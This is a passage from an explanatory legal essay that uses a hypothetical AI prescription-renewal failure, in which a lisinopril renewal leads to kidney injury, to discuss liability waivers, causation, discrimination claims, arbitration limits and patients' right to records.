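The patient in the opening example takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and tells the program that they have been vomiting for three days. Doctors often advise patients to pause this drug when they are dehydrated, because the combination can damage the kidneys. A rule in the program should send such answers to a doctor, but a recent, untested update has disabled it. The program renews the drug without a warning, and two days later the patient is in hospital with a kidney injury.

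The patient's click gives the company little legal protection. The patient accepted "the risk of AI error" without seeing an error rate, so at most they accepted an unknown risk. The sentence they agreed to also did not mention negligence or compensation, whereas the Santa Barbara release expressly covered injuries caused by any negligent act. A court might well find that the patient had not released the company from liability.

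If the full terms do contain a clear release, it would be void for this injury in Britain and would probably fail under *Tunkl* in California. Utah's Supreme Court used the same factors in *Berry v. Greater Park City* (2007), where it upheld a ski racer's release for ordinary negligence. A prescription is much more necessary than a ski race, so the patient would have a good chance of defeating the release in Utah too.

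An appeal can't undo the injury, but in the EU the patient could still demand that a person review the decision, which might prevent another bad renewal.

The patient still has to prove their case. The missing test is good evidence of negligence, but the company could argue that the renewal didn't cause the injury if the patient had tablets left and would have taken them anyway. The patient could reply that a doctor would have told them to stop. The claim would be much weaker if the patient had not mentioned the vomiting. If the rule had worked properly and the injury came from a kidney problem that no reasonable check would have found, the patient would probably get nothing in a negligence claim, with or without the click.

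Suppose the rule failed only for patients who answered in Spanish. The patient might then also have a discrimination claim, which the click wouldn't waive, but only if a discrimination law covers the company. The main US ban on discrimination in healthcare applies largely to providers that receive federal money, and a $4 cash service may not receive any.

An American patient may have to bring all this to an arbitrator if the terms require it, as Doctronic's do for people who don't opt out within 30 days. The arbitrator would then usually decide whether the release was valid, and a court would rarely correct a mistake about *Tunkl*. The company would need an arbitration clause that covered the renewal itself. Under the California law in LegiScan's *CA SB82*, dispute terms in a consumer agreement can cover only the product or service the agreement provides, and consumers can't waive this limit.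 The company couldn't, for example, use an arbitration clause in a separate contract for its fitness app against the claim about the tablets.

Whoever hears the claim, the patient will need the company's record of their answers and of what the program did with them. In the EU and the UK, patients have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and in the United States most healthcare providers must give patients their records on request. The patient should ask for the record early, before the company replaces the program or deletes old data.
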